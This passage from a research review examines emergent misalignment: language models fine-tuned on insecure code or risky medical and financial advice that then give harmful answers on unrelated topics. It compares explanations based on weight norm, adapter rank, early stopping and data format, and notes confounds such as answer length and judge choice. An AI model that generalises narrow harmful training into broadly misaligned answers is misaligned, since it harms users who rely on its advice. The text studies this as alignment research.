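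A small Δ can also change behavior substantially. The general solution altered the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, on medical as well as general questions, although it usually needed less norm. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model gained a well-developed concept of misalignment in pretraining, so a small change in the right direction has large effects. If so, general misalignment needs little norm because of what the model had already learned, and it might need more in a network trained from scratch.

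In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier learning affects the spread of misalignment, using artificial data so that they could control pretraining. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which they arbitrarily labeled aligned and misaligned. They pretrained a small language model from scratch, trained it to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one narrow setting. Misalignment spread further for tasks that the model had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread further when more of the pretraining data had been misaligned. These results fit the idea that pretraining determines which changes are easy to make, although the experiment measured only behavior and the labels had no moral content.

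The same idea could favor good behavior. In experiments on ordinary text, Askin and colleagues took models that narrow training had made misaligned and fine-tuned them on aligned answers to one kind of request about one subject. For almost any choice of request and subject, misaligned answers fell close to zero on the other requests and subjects too. If broad generalization is a sign of low norm, returning to alignment takes no more norm than becoming misaligned did. But the models had been aligned before the experiment, so they may only have been recovering an earlier state.

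### Later evidence on emergent misalignment

If general misalignment is the easiest way to fit the narrow data, changing the path of training shouldn't readily produce an alternative. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another while reaching a similar or lower training loss. Across models and data sets, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. This supports the claim that training tends toward the general solution, but loss alone is again enough to explain the results.

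Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, directly varied a constraint on the parameters, the rank of a low-rank adapter. He suggested that such an adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill, so training changes the model's general character instead. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around 50. The decline at higher ranks fits his explanation, but the lower misalignment at small ranks doesn't, unless those adapters had trouble learning the task. Rank is also different from norm, since a rank-1 adapter can change the weights by a very large amount.

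The timing of misalignment is a problem for any explanation based on slow decay. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps. Where misalignment appeared, it came after the model had mostly learned the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8, and its alignment got sharply worse only afterwards. Weight decay has almost no time to act in so short a run, even though the pattern looks like grokking on a small scale. With a learning rate as high as 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decoupled decay would shrink an unused weight by only 0.4 percent in 40 steps.

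Training could still favor small changes because of where it starts. Adapters normally begin with no change to the model, and in linear regression, gradient descent without weight decay finds the perfect fit closest to its starting point. The low norm of general misalignment could therefore help explain why training finds it, even if weight decay has no effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect is less universal than earlier reports suggested. Only two of the 12 models became consistently more misaligned than copies trained on secure code across two random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping early avoided misalignment in every affected run and kept an average of 93 percent of what the model had learned about the task. On medical data, where the training examples are closer in meaning to general misalignment, early stopping avoided the spread of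 untruthful answers in only 67 percent of cases. So training passes through a narrower solution before it reaches general misalignment. If general misalignment is the lowest-norm solution where it appears, then which solution has the lowest norm depends on the model and the data.

Other evidence suggests that these models may not have acquired a general goal at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. Models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose). A model with a general harmful goal shouldn't show such a strong correlation.

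Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in a different format without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. In one model, the internal directions linked to misalignment from medical and from financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. There is therefore no single low-norm concept of "general misalignment" that every kind of harmful training activates.

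Askin and colleagues reached a compatible result by separating each question's topic from its task. Misalignment learned from giving medical advice spread readily to financial advice but less readily to summarizing medical text. Among questions of the same kind, models gave more harmful answers when the question left more room for a plausible one. Some of the apparent difference in goals may therefore come from how much opportunity the questions gave for harmful answers.

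Researchers also disagree about definitions. When a critic doubted that emergent misalignment exists, Soligo treated the disagreement as one about what counts as "broad". She counts misalignment as broad if it spreads across subjects, as when training on wrong advice about vitamins affects answers unrelated to medicine. By that standard the spread is real, though it need not be uniform. Measurement adds to the uncertainty, because most of these studies use another language model to score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the scores of identical answers shift substantially with the choice of judge and threshold, and calls the reason for the broad spread an open question.

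Surface features of the data can also make a model's alignment seem to change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover from misalignment after 40 safe examples and then to resist further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Quick recovery in other experiments is therefore weak evidence that alignment takes little norm, unless the two sets of answers are similar in length and style.

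These experiments changed the data, the adapter's rank, the learning-rate schedule and the stopping time. A direct test of weight decay would fine-tune the same model on bad medical advice at several values of λ, including zero, and compare general misalignment at equal medical loss. If low norm favors the general solution, runs with decay on the adapter should show more misalignment than runs without it. Repeating the test with all parameters trainable, and with decay toward either zero or the pretrained weights, would show whether the norm that matters is that of the weights themselves or of their change from the pretrained values.
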